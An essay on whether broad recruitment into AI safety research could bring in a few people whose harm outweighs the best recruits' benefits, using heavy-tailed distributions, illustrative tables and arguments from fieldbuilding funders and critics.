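# Harmful extremes in AI safety research, and what they mean for broad recruitment

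## Heavy tails, recruitment and the ways research can do harm

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Technical researchers study how AI systems work internally, how to train them to behave as intended and how to test them for dangerous abilities. Non-technical work covers regulation, company policy and public advocacy. The field is small, and its funders spend heavily on bringing in newcomers. A common argument for that spending is that a few researchers achieve far more than the rest, so broad recruitment is worth the money if it finds even one of them. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a version of this argument. It describes talent as often "heavy-tailed", with top performers considerably more productive than their peers.

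If a few people can do far more good than everyone else, a few may also be able to do far more harm, and broad recruitment could bring in both groups.

### Impact and heavy tails

A person's impact is the difference their work makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a researcher publishes a method for detecting deception by AI systems in March, and another group would have published the same method in September. The researcher's impact is six months of earlier access to the method. If someone takes a job that an almost equally good candidate would have taken, their impact is only the difference between how well the two would do it. Impact is negative when the work leaves the world worse off than it would otherwise have been.

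80,000 Hours reasons this way about BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. More than 7,000 people have taken part, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. Many would have joined the field anyway, but if the courses made each of them only 10% more likely to join, BlueDot would still deserve credit for nearly 100 careers. This is a sensible way to count careers, but it treats every career as a gain. If some careers do harm, the value of recruiting people can't be worked out from the number of careers alone.

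An invented example shows how much can depend on one person. The table gives the impact of ten researchers, in arbitrary units, in two versions of a field that differ only in researcher A.

| Researcher | Field with one extreme benefit | Field with one extreme benefit and one extreme harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −120 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 2 |
| G | 2 | 2 |
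| H | 3 | 3 |
| I | 3 | 3 |
| J | 85 | 85 |
| Total | 100 | −20 |
| Median | 2 | 2 |

Without the extreme harm, J accounts for 85 of the 100 units. Someone who had met only the other nine researchers would put the average below 2, when the true average is 10. With the extreme harm, nine of the ten researchers still do some good and the typical researcher is as useful as before, but the field does harm overall. In both versions, the median is almost useless for estimating the total.

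A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are common enough to make up much of the total. Quantities such as adult height instead follow a bell curve fairly well. On a bell curve, about one value in 44 lies more than two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average, about one in 32,000 lies more than four above, and practically none lie more than eight above. Heavy tails thin out much more slowly. Suppose that one researcher in 44 exceeds some level of impact. In a typical heavy-tailed distribution, one in 176 might exceed twice that level and one in 704 four times that level, with every further doubling of the level again dividing the share of researchers by four.

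The tail index measures how fast extreme values become rare. A lower index means a heavier tail. In the example just given the index is 2, because each doubling of the level divides the number of people above it by 2², or four. With an index of 3, each doubling divides the number by eight, and with an index of 1 it only halves it. Small changes in the index can have a large effect on how much of the total comes from the people at the top. In the Pareto distribution, the simplest heavy-tailed distribution of this kind, the top 1% of people account for about 5% of the total at an index of 3, 10% at an index of 2, and roughly two thirds at an index of 1.1. The index also determines how quickly the largest value grows as a group gets bigger.

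The distribution of impact has a beneficial tail of extremely good outcomes and a harmful tail of extremely bad ones. Each can have its own tail index, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other. The claim that talent is heavy-tailed is about productivity, which cannot fall below zero. It supports a heavy beneficial tail fairly directly, but it supports a heavy harmful tail only if the qualities that make people productive also make their mistakes more harmful. Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea have argued that the usual reasons for expecting a heavy beneficial tail are also reasons for expecting a heavy harmful one.

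### The field and its recruits

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the most detailed recent headcount, estimates that there are about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work. The total of 1,100 is up from 400 in 2022, which is growth of about 40% a year. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few dozen people worked full time on the problem in 2017.

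The figure of 1,100 is probably too low. It dates from 2025, and McAleese counted only people at organisations he could identify as working on AI safety, which leaves out academics who do such research without using the name. He also seems to have undercounted staff at the large AI companies. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough estimate of how many people at these companies focus on safety (Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*). According to a second-hand account, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese counted well under half as many at the same companies. BlueDot's figure is even harder to reconcile with his, since its nearly 1,000 former participants would make up about nine tenths of his entire field. McAleese and BlueDot most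 likely define the field differently.

Funders use the term capacity-building for programmes that bring people into the field and train them. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work, and its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. Bergal wrote *The case for AI safety capacity building work* as a member of this team, which has 11 staff and makes up a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking capacity. The team's grantees include student groups, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and several research fellowships.

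These efforts appear to change careers. In 2023 the team asked 329 people to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their career paths, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25%. But the survey is limited as evidence of the value of recruitment, because the team chose respondents who were already doing work it considered impactful or who seemed likely to. It therefore provides little information about recruits who left or whose work did damage.

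Fellowships are the main route from interest to employment. A fellow typically spends a few months on a project under an experienced mentor, with a stipend. More than 20 research fellowships have started in recent years. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run such programmes, expect research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. 80,000 Hours reports the lower figure, alongside only about 300 fellows in non-research programmes. Even 2,000 is more than McAleese's headcount for the whole field. The comparison overstates how fast the field is growing, because some people attend several fellowships and not everyone stays, but it shows roughly how large the intake is.

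MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest cohort so far. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, the announcement for the following round, reports 527 alumni. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% work in AI safety or security, and 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. MATS is now moving to three cohorts a year and has added a track for people who want to found organisations. Founders usually have more influence on outcomes than junior researchers, for good or ill, so a programme that produces founders affects both tails more than you would expect from its number of graduates.

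Broad recruitment means bringing many people into AI safety with light selection, in the hope of finding the few best. The fellowships only partly fit that description. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of entry routes, notes that most of the programmes it lists require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. But competition is intense. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the programme's admissions data.

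Selection is much lighter at the edge of the field, in open courses, student groups and public appeals. The appeals have become more urgent. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, used to answer "Yeah, maybe" when listeners asked whether they should switch to AI safety. In 2026 Rodriguez told them in *It's still up to us in 2027* that "we need literally everybody who can help to help".

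### Five kinds of harm

Safety research can do harm in at least five ways. Work on making AI systems safe can also make them more capable, which is called a capabilities spillover. An influential research programme can rest on a mistake, so that many people spend years on it while better ideas go unexplored. A researcher can publish an information hazard, which is a true finding whose spread can cause harm, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards. A flawed test or an overconfident claim can create false assurance, leading a company or government to release or approve a system it wrongly believes is safe. One person's misconduct or public error can damage the whole field's reputation and drive away allies.

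Some of these harms take more standing to cause than others. Anyone with an internet connection can publish a dangerous finding, but hardly any newcomer can redirect a whole field's research, because that takes a reputation, an organisation or control over funding. If most serious damage comes from established figures, admitting more beginners raises the risk slowly, as a few of them become influential, whereas the risk rises as soon as they arrive if beginners can do such damage themselves.

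Recruiters can also do harm directly. Bergal lists misrepresenting key ideas to broad audiences, alienating people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, and "empowering individuals who ultimately make the ecosystem worse". Only the last concerns harm done by the recruits themselves. A badly run course could put off a hundred capable people without bringing in a single harmful researcher, and better courses would fix that without changing how many people the field admits.

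### Three separate questions

People who disagree about harm in AI safety often conflate three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether harmful extremes exist, meaning that someone in the field has done, or could do, harm comparable to the greatest good that anyone in it has done. The second is whether the field's total impact is negative. The third is whether the marginal recruit, the next person who enters because recruitment widens, has a negative expected impact.

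If A's impact in the table were −50 instead of −120, the harm would still be extreme, but the field's total would be +50. A negative total would not show that the field should stop recruiting, because the damage might come from a few decisions by early leaders that no newcomer could repeat, and new people might help to repair it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think the field's effect so far has been mostly negative, for instance because it drew attention to AI's economic potential and so sped up progress. It adds that these people could still support the particular work they think is beneficial.

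A positive total also does not show that the marginal recruit will do good. Bergal judges that the work of groups concerned with global catastrophic risks has been very positive on net, even after counting "substantial negatives" such as the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who gave heavily to such causes before his conviction for fraud. But that judgement covers past work as a whole. Earlier recruits may have been unusually committed or able, and those added by a wider search could be worse, or simply different. 80,000 Hours argues that harmful outcomes of recruitment are significantly rarer than good ones. This is probably true, but where tails are heavy, rare harms can outweigh more common benefits, as in the example of the field with nine helpful researchers and a negative total.

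Whether the expected impact of a marginal recruit is positive or negative can depend on a probability too small to measure well. Suppose that out of every 100 additional recruits, 98 have an impact of +1 each, one has an impact of +85 and one has an impact of −200. Their total impact is −17, or −0.17 per person. If the harmful recruit appears only once in 200 people, and an ordinary recruit fills the other place, the expected impact rises to about +0.8 per person. It would be difficult to tell from experience which rate is correct. Among 527 people, the number of MATS alumni, we would expect about five such harmful careers at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

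## The case that the best recruits outweigh the harmful ones

The people who fund and run recruitment programmes accept that some recruits do harm. They think such cases are rare because most unsuccessful work has no effect, so the gains from the best recruits have little harm to outweigh.

### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal starts from the multiplier argument in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. You can spend some time on research or policy yourself, or spend the same time persuading an equally talented friend to take it up for the rest of their career. If the friend agrees, you almost double your lifetime impact, because you have added a whole career and given up only a small part of your own. Bergal says the argument depends on how good your own work would have been and on how easy it is to persuade people as talented as you are.

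A single inequality captures the reasoning. Suppose a recruiter reaches n people and raises each one's chance of joining the field by p. If the average career gained this way is worth v, and the recruiter could have produced w by working on the problem directly, recruiting is the better choice when

n × p × v > w

In the BlueDot example from 80,000 Hours, n × p is about 100 careers. BlueDot has seven staff, so that is about 14 careers per staff member. Some of the credit belongs to outside course facilitators, and some alumni will leave the field, but even a third of 14 is well above the one career each staff member gave up.

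Neither of Bergal's premises addresses whether v is positive or negative. In her example, a positive v hardly needs defending, since the friend is as talented as you are and you presumably think your own work does good. But programmes mostly recruit strangers, and if the average stranger's career did harm, a better recruiter would do more harm. Evidence that programmes reach many people and change their plans is evidence about n and p, and however strong it is, it can't establish whether v is positive.

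Bergal therefore thinks that many of the people whom organisations such as Anthropic's safety teams and the UK's AI Security Institute are now hiring at the margin could found or help to start capacity-building organisations, and would have more impact by doing so. She calls this an intuition and says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. She has acted on it, though. In 2021 she split her time between grants for technical research and grants for capacity-building, and she later moved entirely to capacity-building because she judged that team several times more impactful, perhaps ten times. She thinks the opportunities in technical grantmaking have improved since then.

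Some people who run research organisations agree with her. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research group Redwood, told Bergal that capacity-building leaves the world somewhat better off every year. He said that a rule of thumb that would have advised against working on MATS in its early days "seems to have gotten wrecked by posterity". His support is more informative than a recruiter's would be, because Redwood competes with recruiters for the same talented people. However, Redwood has also run training bootcamps, and Bergal chose whom to ask.

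### What the surveys measured

Bergal's evidence that people are persuadable comes mainly from two surveys by her team. In the 2023 survey, 60% of respondents named something that the team funded. 80,000 Hours was named by 20%, conferences of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, by 12%, and the writings of the early AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky by 11%. Only six people named MATS, but the answers mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022, when MATS was new. Bergal warns that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence it was measuring, and that a survey from a funder may have primed people to think of the programmes it funds.

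Coefficient Giving published much more about the 2020 survey, which it ran under its old name, Open Philanthropy. It invited 242 people working on AI risk, biosecurity and related problems, and 217 replied. Each could claim $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Advisers in each field had nominated most of them. An adviser was supposed to nominate someone only if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent that person from being barred from the field.

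The questionnaire covered harm as well as benefit. Respondents rated 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups on a scale that Open Philanthropy converted into points, from −10 for something that had hindered their positive impact a lot to +10 for something that had helped a lot. Every item scored above zero, and for all but a few, negative answers made up less than 10% of the points. The best items scored about 40 times as much as the worst. Before the survey, the team had thought it plausible that a few efforts were more than 100 times as impactful as the rest, but the results led it to lean towards smaller differences. The scale may partly explain this result, since no answer could count for more than ten times as much as a slight benefit or a slight harm.

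More importantly, the question was whether a programme had helped or hindered the respondent, so it couldn't detect harm the respondent went on to do. A researcher who believes in a damaging project would report that the programme that led to it had helped a lot.

Self-reports like these can also change with how the question is asked. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents saw it on a list, but 13th or 15th when they named influences unprompted. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted their earlier answers once they saw the list, choosing an organisation or publication they had left out of their top influences over one they had included.

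The 2020 survey also missed people who were never invited to take it. Eli Rose, who ran it with Claire Zabel, calls the results "primarily data about success stories", because they capture very little about people who set out towards this work and then turned away. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, an open survey of the effective altruism movement with roughly ten times as many respondents, gives some idea of what that selection left out. In it, 57.5% said that none of the listed factors had harmed their involvement, so more than 40% named at least one. The two surveys asked different questions, so this doesn't show that bad experiences were four times as common in the wider group, and neither reached many people who had left altogether.

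The results also depend on the funder's opinions, because Open Philanthropy and its advisers weighted each respondent by their best guess at the altruistic value of that person's career. They stressed how uncertain these guesses were. OpenAI did much better in the weighted results than in the unweighted ones, because its employees tended to receive high weights and to credit their employer. Someone who thinks OpenAI has made the world more dangerous would want to give some of those employees negative weights. Nobody seems to have received one, since the team plotted the weights on a logarithmic scale, which can't show negative numbers.

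The careers that Bergal presents as successes raise the same difficulty. They include a safety researcher at Google DeepMind and an alignment researcher at OpenAI, but a commenter on her post hopes that recruitment will send few people to the AI companies. In the 2023 survey, seven people named "FTXF", apparently the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's collapsed exchange, FTX, among their top influences, and they may have been right about its influence on their own careers.

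The surveys do establish that programmes change people's careers. To show that these changes do good, people who hold this position need cases whose results outsiders can judge, and their best examples are organisations. Marius Hobbhahn attended MATS in early 2023, concluded that nobody was testing AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and founded Apollo Research to do it. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Bergal admits that she cherry-picked her examples to some extent, but this one links a programme to a body of work that anyone can examine.

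### Why harm might be rare

Bergal discusses the harms of recruitment in an appendix, where she calls them "real and material". She judges that the good has outweighed them, but she describes this as a personal best guess and says she has heard arguments to the contrary, which she mostly doesn't cover. She expects most efforts to be very positive when "thoughtful, high-context individuals", meaning people who know the field well, carry them out. This condition applies only to the recruiters, who could meet it and still admit a reckless researcher.

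80,000 Hours gives more specific reasons to think that recruitment rarely backfires. Most often it just prompts people to think harder about their careers, and they tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them. A mediocre introduction more often makes people curious than puts them off. These reasons seem plausible, but they mostly concern people who receive bad advice or lose interest, rather than people who take good advice, rise quickly and then make a serious mistake.

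Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, made a more general argument when asked to imagine that, 100 years from now, his research had clearly been bad for the long-term future, and to say what had happened. He suggested that he might have crowded out better researchers, made people less worried than they should be, or persuaded others of false conclusions. He noted that if he is 80% confident of something and convinces people of it, there is still a 20% chance that he has pushed them the wrong way.

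But he added that, for people making a serious effort to do good, the possibility that the "work doesn't matter" is usually far more important than the possibility that it does net harm. He thinks people who dwell on large downsides often greatly overestimate how easy it is to change the world by accident, since large changes usually take a lot of effort. If he is right, and safety researchers put their effort into safety, their large effects should mostly be good, and most of their failures should have little effect either way.

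Most failures probably achieve nothing, as in most fields, but the harmful tail could still be heavy. Suppose that out of 100 recruits, 97 achieve nothing, two have an impact of +50 each and one has an impact of −100. The total impact is zero, even though 97 of the 98 failures are harmless. The case for a thin tail therefore depends on the separate claim that large accidental harms are rare.

Christiano limits that claim. He grants that the average project in the world has fairly large negative effects relative to its positive ones. He suspects that about half of all well-intentioned actions make the world worse in hindsight through unforeseeable knock-on effects, though such effects give no reason to expect harm in advance. He also expects the balance of benefit and harm to differ when people seek political power or try to undermine other people's plans. He has some sympathy for extreme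 caution in biosecurity, but he doesn't extend it to ordinary AI research or policy work.

His own list of possible harms points to a further limit on the claim that big effects take effort. A well-known researcher's errors spread without extra effort because people already follow that researcher's work. The claim is therefore most convincing for the typical recruit, who has no such audience, and least convincing for the few who become leaders, the people broad recruitment is meant to find.

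### Kidd's reply on movement building

In 2023 Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, replied on its behalf to critics who said that programmes like it were growing the field too fast. They worried that there would be more aspiring researchers than jobs, that some recruits would end up making AI systems more capable, and that naive or deferential newcomers would lower the field's standards of reasoning. He accepted that all three concerns were real.

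On jobs, he pointed out that three alumni had already started teams or organisations that hired others. To discourage deference, MATS told participants to "download but don't defer" to their mentors' views. A month into the in-person phase, each participant had to write a plan explaining which threat their project addressed and how it would help. Several switched mentors when their interests diverged.

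Kidd answered the worry about capabilities most fully. The median participant was already a graduate student in machine learning or a related subject, so most would have worked in AI anyway. MATS advertised mainly within the AI safety community, expected applicants to know the basics of AI safety already, and paid much less than an industry internship. Kidd estimated that one additional typical MATS participant working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers did unimportant work and safety had more easy problems left. He thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce even one to five capabilities researchers, and by his estimate one additional safety researcher would make up for all five.

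A commenter under Bergal's post illustrates this reasoning with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each side, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. That is an improvement only if the ratio is what matters. If capabilities work also brings dangerous systems closer, the extra 500 capabilities researchers do harm that the ratio doesn't measure.

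Kidd's exchange rate is just as uncertain. In the same 2026 discussion, a commenter who refers to MATS graduates as "our alumni" put the break-even point nearer to 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, while conceding that 10 wasn't crazy. These estimates of the central number differ tenfold, and no calculation supports either. Both also compare typical researchers, but heavy tails mean that a few unusual ones could decide the outcome.

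The reply also defends selective recruitment. Its best points rely on entry requirements and participants' existing expertise, which an open course or a public appeal lacks. When MATS advertised more widely for its summer 2023 cohort, including through a popular YouTube channel, it expected the average quality of applicants to fall somewhat.

### What would change their minds

Kidd's 2023 estimate implies that a programme does net harm once it sends more than five to ten people into capabilities work for every person it adds to safety. No serious programme is likely to do that badly, and at a rate of 100 to 1, net harm would be almost impossible. Counts of where alumni work could therefore hardly change the mind of someone who accepts these rates. That person could reconsider given evidence that a few alumni had sped up progress far more than typical capabilities researchers do, because it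 would undermine the rates themselves.

Christiano is comfortable with the risk that safety research speeds up AI, provided that alignment work is helping more than a little. Evidence that it makes little difference would undermine the claim that its benefit outweighs the harm.

Bergal's view depends on her reading of the field's history, so she would have to change it if the people programmes brought in turned out to have done about as much harm as good. Her surveys could not have shown this. A better study would follow everyone who entered through a programme, including those who left, and would ask assessors who disagree about AI to score each career, with no lower limit on the scores. Comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out would help show what the programme itself changed. Even so, a study of several hundred people could easily miss a harm that occurs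 once in a thousand careers. A few well-documented cases of serious harm, traced back to how the people responsible entered the field, would be more informative.

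## The case that harm is as heavy-tailed as benefit

Christiano thinks large accidental harms are rare. In *Counterproductive Altruism* (*Philosophical Perspectives*, 2020), Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that anyone who expects a few extraordinary benefits should also expect a few extraordinary harms. They were writing about charity in general, and some of their arguments apply to research careers better than others.

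### The heavy tail hypothesis

Kokotajlo and Oprea begin with effective altruism, whose search for the very best way to do good makes sense if the best charity does hundreds of times as much good as a typical one. They concede that the search can look like an unhealthy obsession with maximisation. An Olympic swimmer might want a swimsuit that is 3% faster, but few donors would spend weeks looking for a charity that is 3% better. The premise behind the search, which they call the heavy tail hypothesis, is that the best causes, interventions and charities do orders of magnitude more good than average ones, and account for a substantial part of all the good that altruists do.

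If the hypothesis is true, it makes sense to research charities before giving, and to fund long shots in the hope of an occasional huge success. Funding long shots this way is called hits-based giving, and broad recruitment applies the same approach to people. It also makes sense to distrust historical averages, since a run of ordinary results may not include a huge success yet.

This reasoning covers only the beneficial tail. That is safe if failed interventions do no harm, or if the probability of harm falls very quickly as the harm gets larger. Neither assumption holds if the harmful tail is heavy.

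### Three arguments that apply in both directions

Effective altruists often support the hypothesis with examples of extreme success, but examples of extreme harm are also easy to find. Thomas Midgley Jr. invented leaded petrol and developed the first commercial use of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. According to The New York Times' *The Brilliant Inventor Who Made Two of History's Biggest Mistakes*, perhaps no other single person did as much damage to human health and the planet with such good intentions. His case suggests that ability can magnify harm, because the world adopted both inventions for the problems they solved.

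Examples like these show that extremes are possible, but they are weak evidence of how common extremes are. We can infer almost nothing from Midgley's career about how many of 1,000 safety researchers will do serious harm. As *Steelmanning the Case Against Unquantifiable Interventions* points out about charity, people look for interventions that work and slowly abandon those that don't, so the successes they find can look heavy-tailed even if the whole distribution isn't. For harm, the bias could go either way. People abandon projects that visibly do damage, which thins the harmful tail, but writers looking for a cautionary tale pick the worst case they can find.

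Systematic studies avoid some of this bias because they compare many interventions on one measure. *Cost-effectiveness distributions, power laws and scale invariance* reports that some distributions of cost-effectiveness are close to power laws, such as the Pareto distribution. But researchers usually study interventions that someone expected to help, so even a complete set of results can miss the worst projects. The nearest equivalent for research careers is data on publications and citations. Researchers cite influential mistakes as well as influential discoveries, so citations measure a researcher's leverage, not whether the work did good. Heavy-tailed citation counts are evidence that a few researchers have far more leverage than the rest, which is as necessary for a heavy tail of harm as for one of benefit.

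Extreme benefits and harms might persist where markets are inefficient. Investors who spot a bargain buy it until the price rises, so huge bargains don't last. Donors have no comparable reason to compete for the best charities, so an exceptional opportunity can go unfunded for years. A harmful charity can also survive, because the people it harms are not the people who pay for it. Safety researchers depend on the opinions of funders and colleagues, who may not learn for a decade whether the work reduced any risk.

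This argument is, if anything, stronger for harm. Competition tends to use up exceptional opportunities, but it doesn't reliably stop harm to outsiders. Leaded petrol, for example, sold well for decades. Still, weak correction means that an extreme harm would last if it occurred, but gives no reason to think that one will occur.

### Crowding out

Kokotajlo and Oprea's own first argument is that a project can do harm by taking the place of a better one. Whatever large goal you pursue, someone else might have reached it without you, and your attempt might stop them. If they would have succeeded and you fail, the loss is as large as your success would have been.

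Suppose a funder will pay for one team to build a reliable test for deception in AI systems, and a working test is worth 100 units. A weaker team with a 30% chance of success applies first and gets the grant. A stronger team, which would have had a 60% chance, sees that the problem is taken and leaves the field. For simplicity, assume the weaker team would otherwise have achieved nothing and the two teams' chances of success are independent. The table shows the weaker team's impact if the stronger team would certainly have done the work, and if there was only a 10% chance that it would have.

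| Impact of the weaker team | Stronger team certain to do the work | One-in-ten chance |
|---|---|---|
| +100 (it succeeds where there would have been no test) | 12% | 28% |
| 0 (the outcome is the same either way) | 46% | 68% |
| −100 (it fails where the stronger team would have succeeded) | 42% | 4% |
| Expected impact | −30 | +24 |

The worst outcome is as extreme as the best in both columns, even though the weaker team does nothing reckless and publishes nothing dangerous. The harm would also go unnoticed, because an observer would see a competent team fail at a hard problem and couldn't distinguish this from a failure that made no difference. Christiano expects most unsuccessful work to have little effect, but some of the failures that appear to support this view may have done great harm.

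In this example, the weaker team's expected impact is negative only if the stronger team had a more than 50% chance of doing the work. The example also assumes that the stronger team does nothing useful instead. If that team moves to another project worth 40 units on average, the weaker team's expected impact rises from −30 to +10. Crowding out also can't destroy more value than the displaced work would have produced.

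Ordinary recruits seldom do much harm by taking someone else's place. When a fellowship admits 120 of 2,200 applicants, the last person admitted usually displaces someone the selectors thought slightly worse. The selectors will sometimes be wrong, but the two candidates are likely to be similar in quality. The risk is greater with founders, because the first organisation to work on a problem can attract the available money and staff before anyone has compared it with the alternatives.

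Ideas can also crowd each other out. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, gives an example in a 2025 interview excerpted in *Quotes*, a collection of remarks about how AI safety work can backfire. An alignment method might excite people enough that they try it instead of another approach, and then fail where the other approach would have worked. A method can cause this harm only if many people adopt it, so its inventor needs a large audience or an unusually persuasive result.

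### Where large effects come from, and what makes them harmful

Kokotajlo and Oprea next argue from the process that generates the data. Estimating the effect of even a narrow type of charity, such as distributing bednets against malaria, usually means multiplying many independent quantities together. Such products tend towards a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. They conclude that the effects of charitable interventions should have a tail at least as heavy as a lognormal's. A lognormal tail eventually thins out faster than a power law, although the two are hard to tell apart in real data.

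A research career plausibly works in a similar way. Suppose that impact depends on ability, choice of problem, persistence, timing and audience, and that each of these either leaves a researcher's impact unchanged or multiplies it by four. Among 32 researchers, one for each combination, the lowest impact is 1 and the highest is 1,024, which is about a third of the group's total of 3,125.

But these numbers are all positive, and multiplying positive numbers always gives a positive result. The argument therefore explains why some effects are enormous, but not why any are harmful. To explain harm, we also have to assume that some work pushes in the wrong direction. We can add this as a sixth factor, equal to +1 for work that helps and −1 for work that does damage. If only the most fortunate of the 32 researchers has a −1, the total falls from 3,125 to 1,077.

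The result depends on which researchers get the −1. Suppose that one researcher in ten works in the wrong direction, regardless of leverage. The harmful tail then has the same shape as the beneficial one but a ninth as many people, and the expected total is a fifth lower than if everyone worked in the right direction. If leverage and direction are unrelated, the expected total is positive whenever most people work in the right direction. A group whose members nearly all do good can do harm overall only if its most influential people are more likely to be wrong than the rest, or wrong in more damaging ways.

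The relationship could run in either direction. Able researchers may notice their own mistakes sooner, and influential work attracts critics. But AI companies have an incentive to take up safety work that also helps them sell products, and colleagues may hesitate to contradict a famous researcher. Neither set of effects is well measured, and the case for a harmful tail heavy enough to matter depends largely on which is stronger.

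It is easier to defend the claim that some safety work does more harm than good. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, distinguishes between safety problems that company leaders and governments can readily understand and problems they are likely to overlook. They probably won't release a system while an obvious problem remains unsolved, so solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems they have overlooked. If he is right, safety work can be harmful on balance even when it achieves exactly what it set out to do.

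### The burden of proof

The last of Kokotajlo and Oprea's new arguments is that before you research a set of interventions, your uncertainty about how effective each one is will range over many orders of magnitude. They therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the range is narrow. A recruiter reading applications from strangers is in roughly this position. If the recruiter also doesn't know whether each applicant will help or do damage, the range of possible effects extends far below zero as well.

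This is a good reason for caution about any one applicant, but weaker evidence that applicants actually differ so much. If 100 sealed boxes each hold the same unknown sum of money, somewhere between $1 and $1 million, your uncertainty about every box covers six orders of magnitude, yet no box is worth more than any other. Recruits' impacts could be partly like this, because they all depend on the same unknown facts, such as how hard AI alignment is. Searching for the best recruit, or screening out the worst, helps only to the extent that the recruits themselves differ.

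Selectors can also revise the starting point by reading an applicant's work, calling a referee, and learning from the field's record. Christiano tries to meet the burden of proof for the harmful tail by claiming that big changes usually take a lot of effort, although he supports this with general reasoning rather than data.

### A class that does harm although most of its members do good

William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, has claimed that you can approximate the value of a class of interventions by the value of its best member. Kokotajlo and Oprea reject this because, when both tails are heavy, you have to consider the worst members as well. A class can then be net negative despite very prominent successes, and even if almost all of its members do good. They suggest that this could be true of foreign aid, food aid or billionaire philanthropy. The invented field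 with nine helpful researchers and a total of −20 is another example. By this reasoning, a success such as Apollo Research shows that recruitment can do a great deal of good, but not that it does good overall.

They conclude only that this could be true, and they don't claim that AI safety is such a class. Settling that would take estimates of how often each extreme occurs and how the extremes change with the number of recruits.

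The harmful tail also creates opportunities to do good, since stopping someone who is about to do enormous damage is an enormous benefit. Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that altruists should research downside risks, and that the best available option may sometimes be to prevent a project rather than start one. In AI safety, a recruit who persuades a colleague to abandon a disastrous plan therefore belongs in the beneficial tail, even if the recruit never publishes anything. A wider search could bring in more of these people too.

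### Karnofsky's odds

Karnofsky is more pessimistic about ordinary cases. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he said of the odds of doing good, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49". He thinks people tend to overestimate how robustly good their actions are, and that the odds would move even closer to 50% if we knew every obscure consideration that mattered. He still calls AI safety a great cause and says he is excited to work in it, but he accepts that his own impact may turn out to be negative.

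Karnofsky's claim differs from Kokotajlo and Oprea's. They describe how a class can do harm even when nearly all of its members do good, whereas by Karnofsky's odds nearly half of all efforts do harm. His claim would matter even if both tails were thin.

Most of his reasons concern policy. He argues that almost anything that affects policy either centralises or decentralises power, and that either could be bad. Most work on AI, including technical alignment research, affects policy in some way. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, described the same difficulty in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. A small number of AI companies would be easier to coordinate and regulate, but very few people would then control very powerful technology. Which danger is worse depends partly on how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin,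 noted that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%.

Karnofsky contrasts this with global health and farm animal welfare, where some people would give the cause lower priority but few are working toward the opposite. The contrast is persuasive for regulation and company strategy, but less so for a junior researcher debugging an evaluation, whose effect on the balance of power is likely to be tiny. He also suggests that a researcher who does great work but annoys the wrong person might be the reason humanity goes extinct. Accidents like that could happen to anyone in any job and could just as easily do good, so, like the unforeseeable effects Christiano described, they give no reason to expect harm in advance.

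If a career in the field were almost as likely to do harm as good, it would be worth much less than recruiters assume. Suppose that a career does either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. With a 50.5% chance of good, its expected impact is +1, compared with +60 if the chance is 80%. But the same odds apply to the work a recruiter could have done directly. In the inequality n × p × v > w, both v and w shrink by the same factor, so recruitment still beats direct work under the same conditions. Both become less valuable relative to work on causes where the direction of impact is clearer.

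### An uncertain sign and an expected value of zero

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about how altruists should act under deep uncertainty, goes further than Karnofsky. In *Quotes* he doubts that anyone can weigh the possible harms of an AI safety intervention against its benefits precisely enough to say whether its expected value is positive or negative "without making an arbitrary call". Avoiding every known harm wouldn't settle the question, because there may be harms and benefits nobody has discovered yet.

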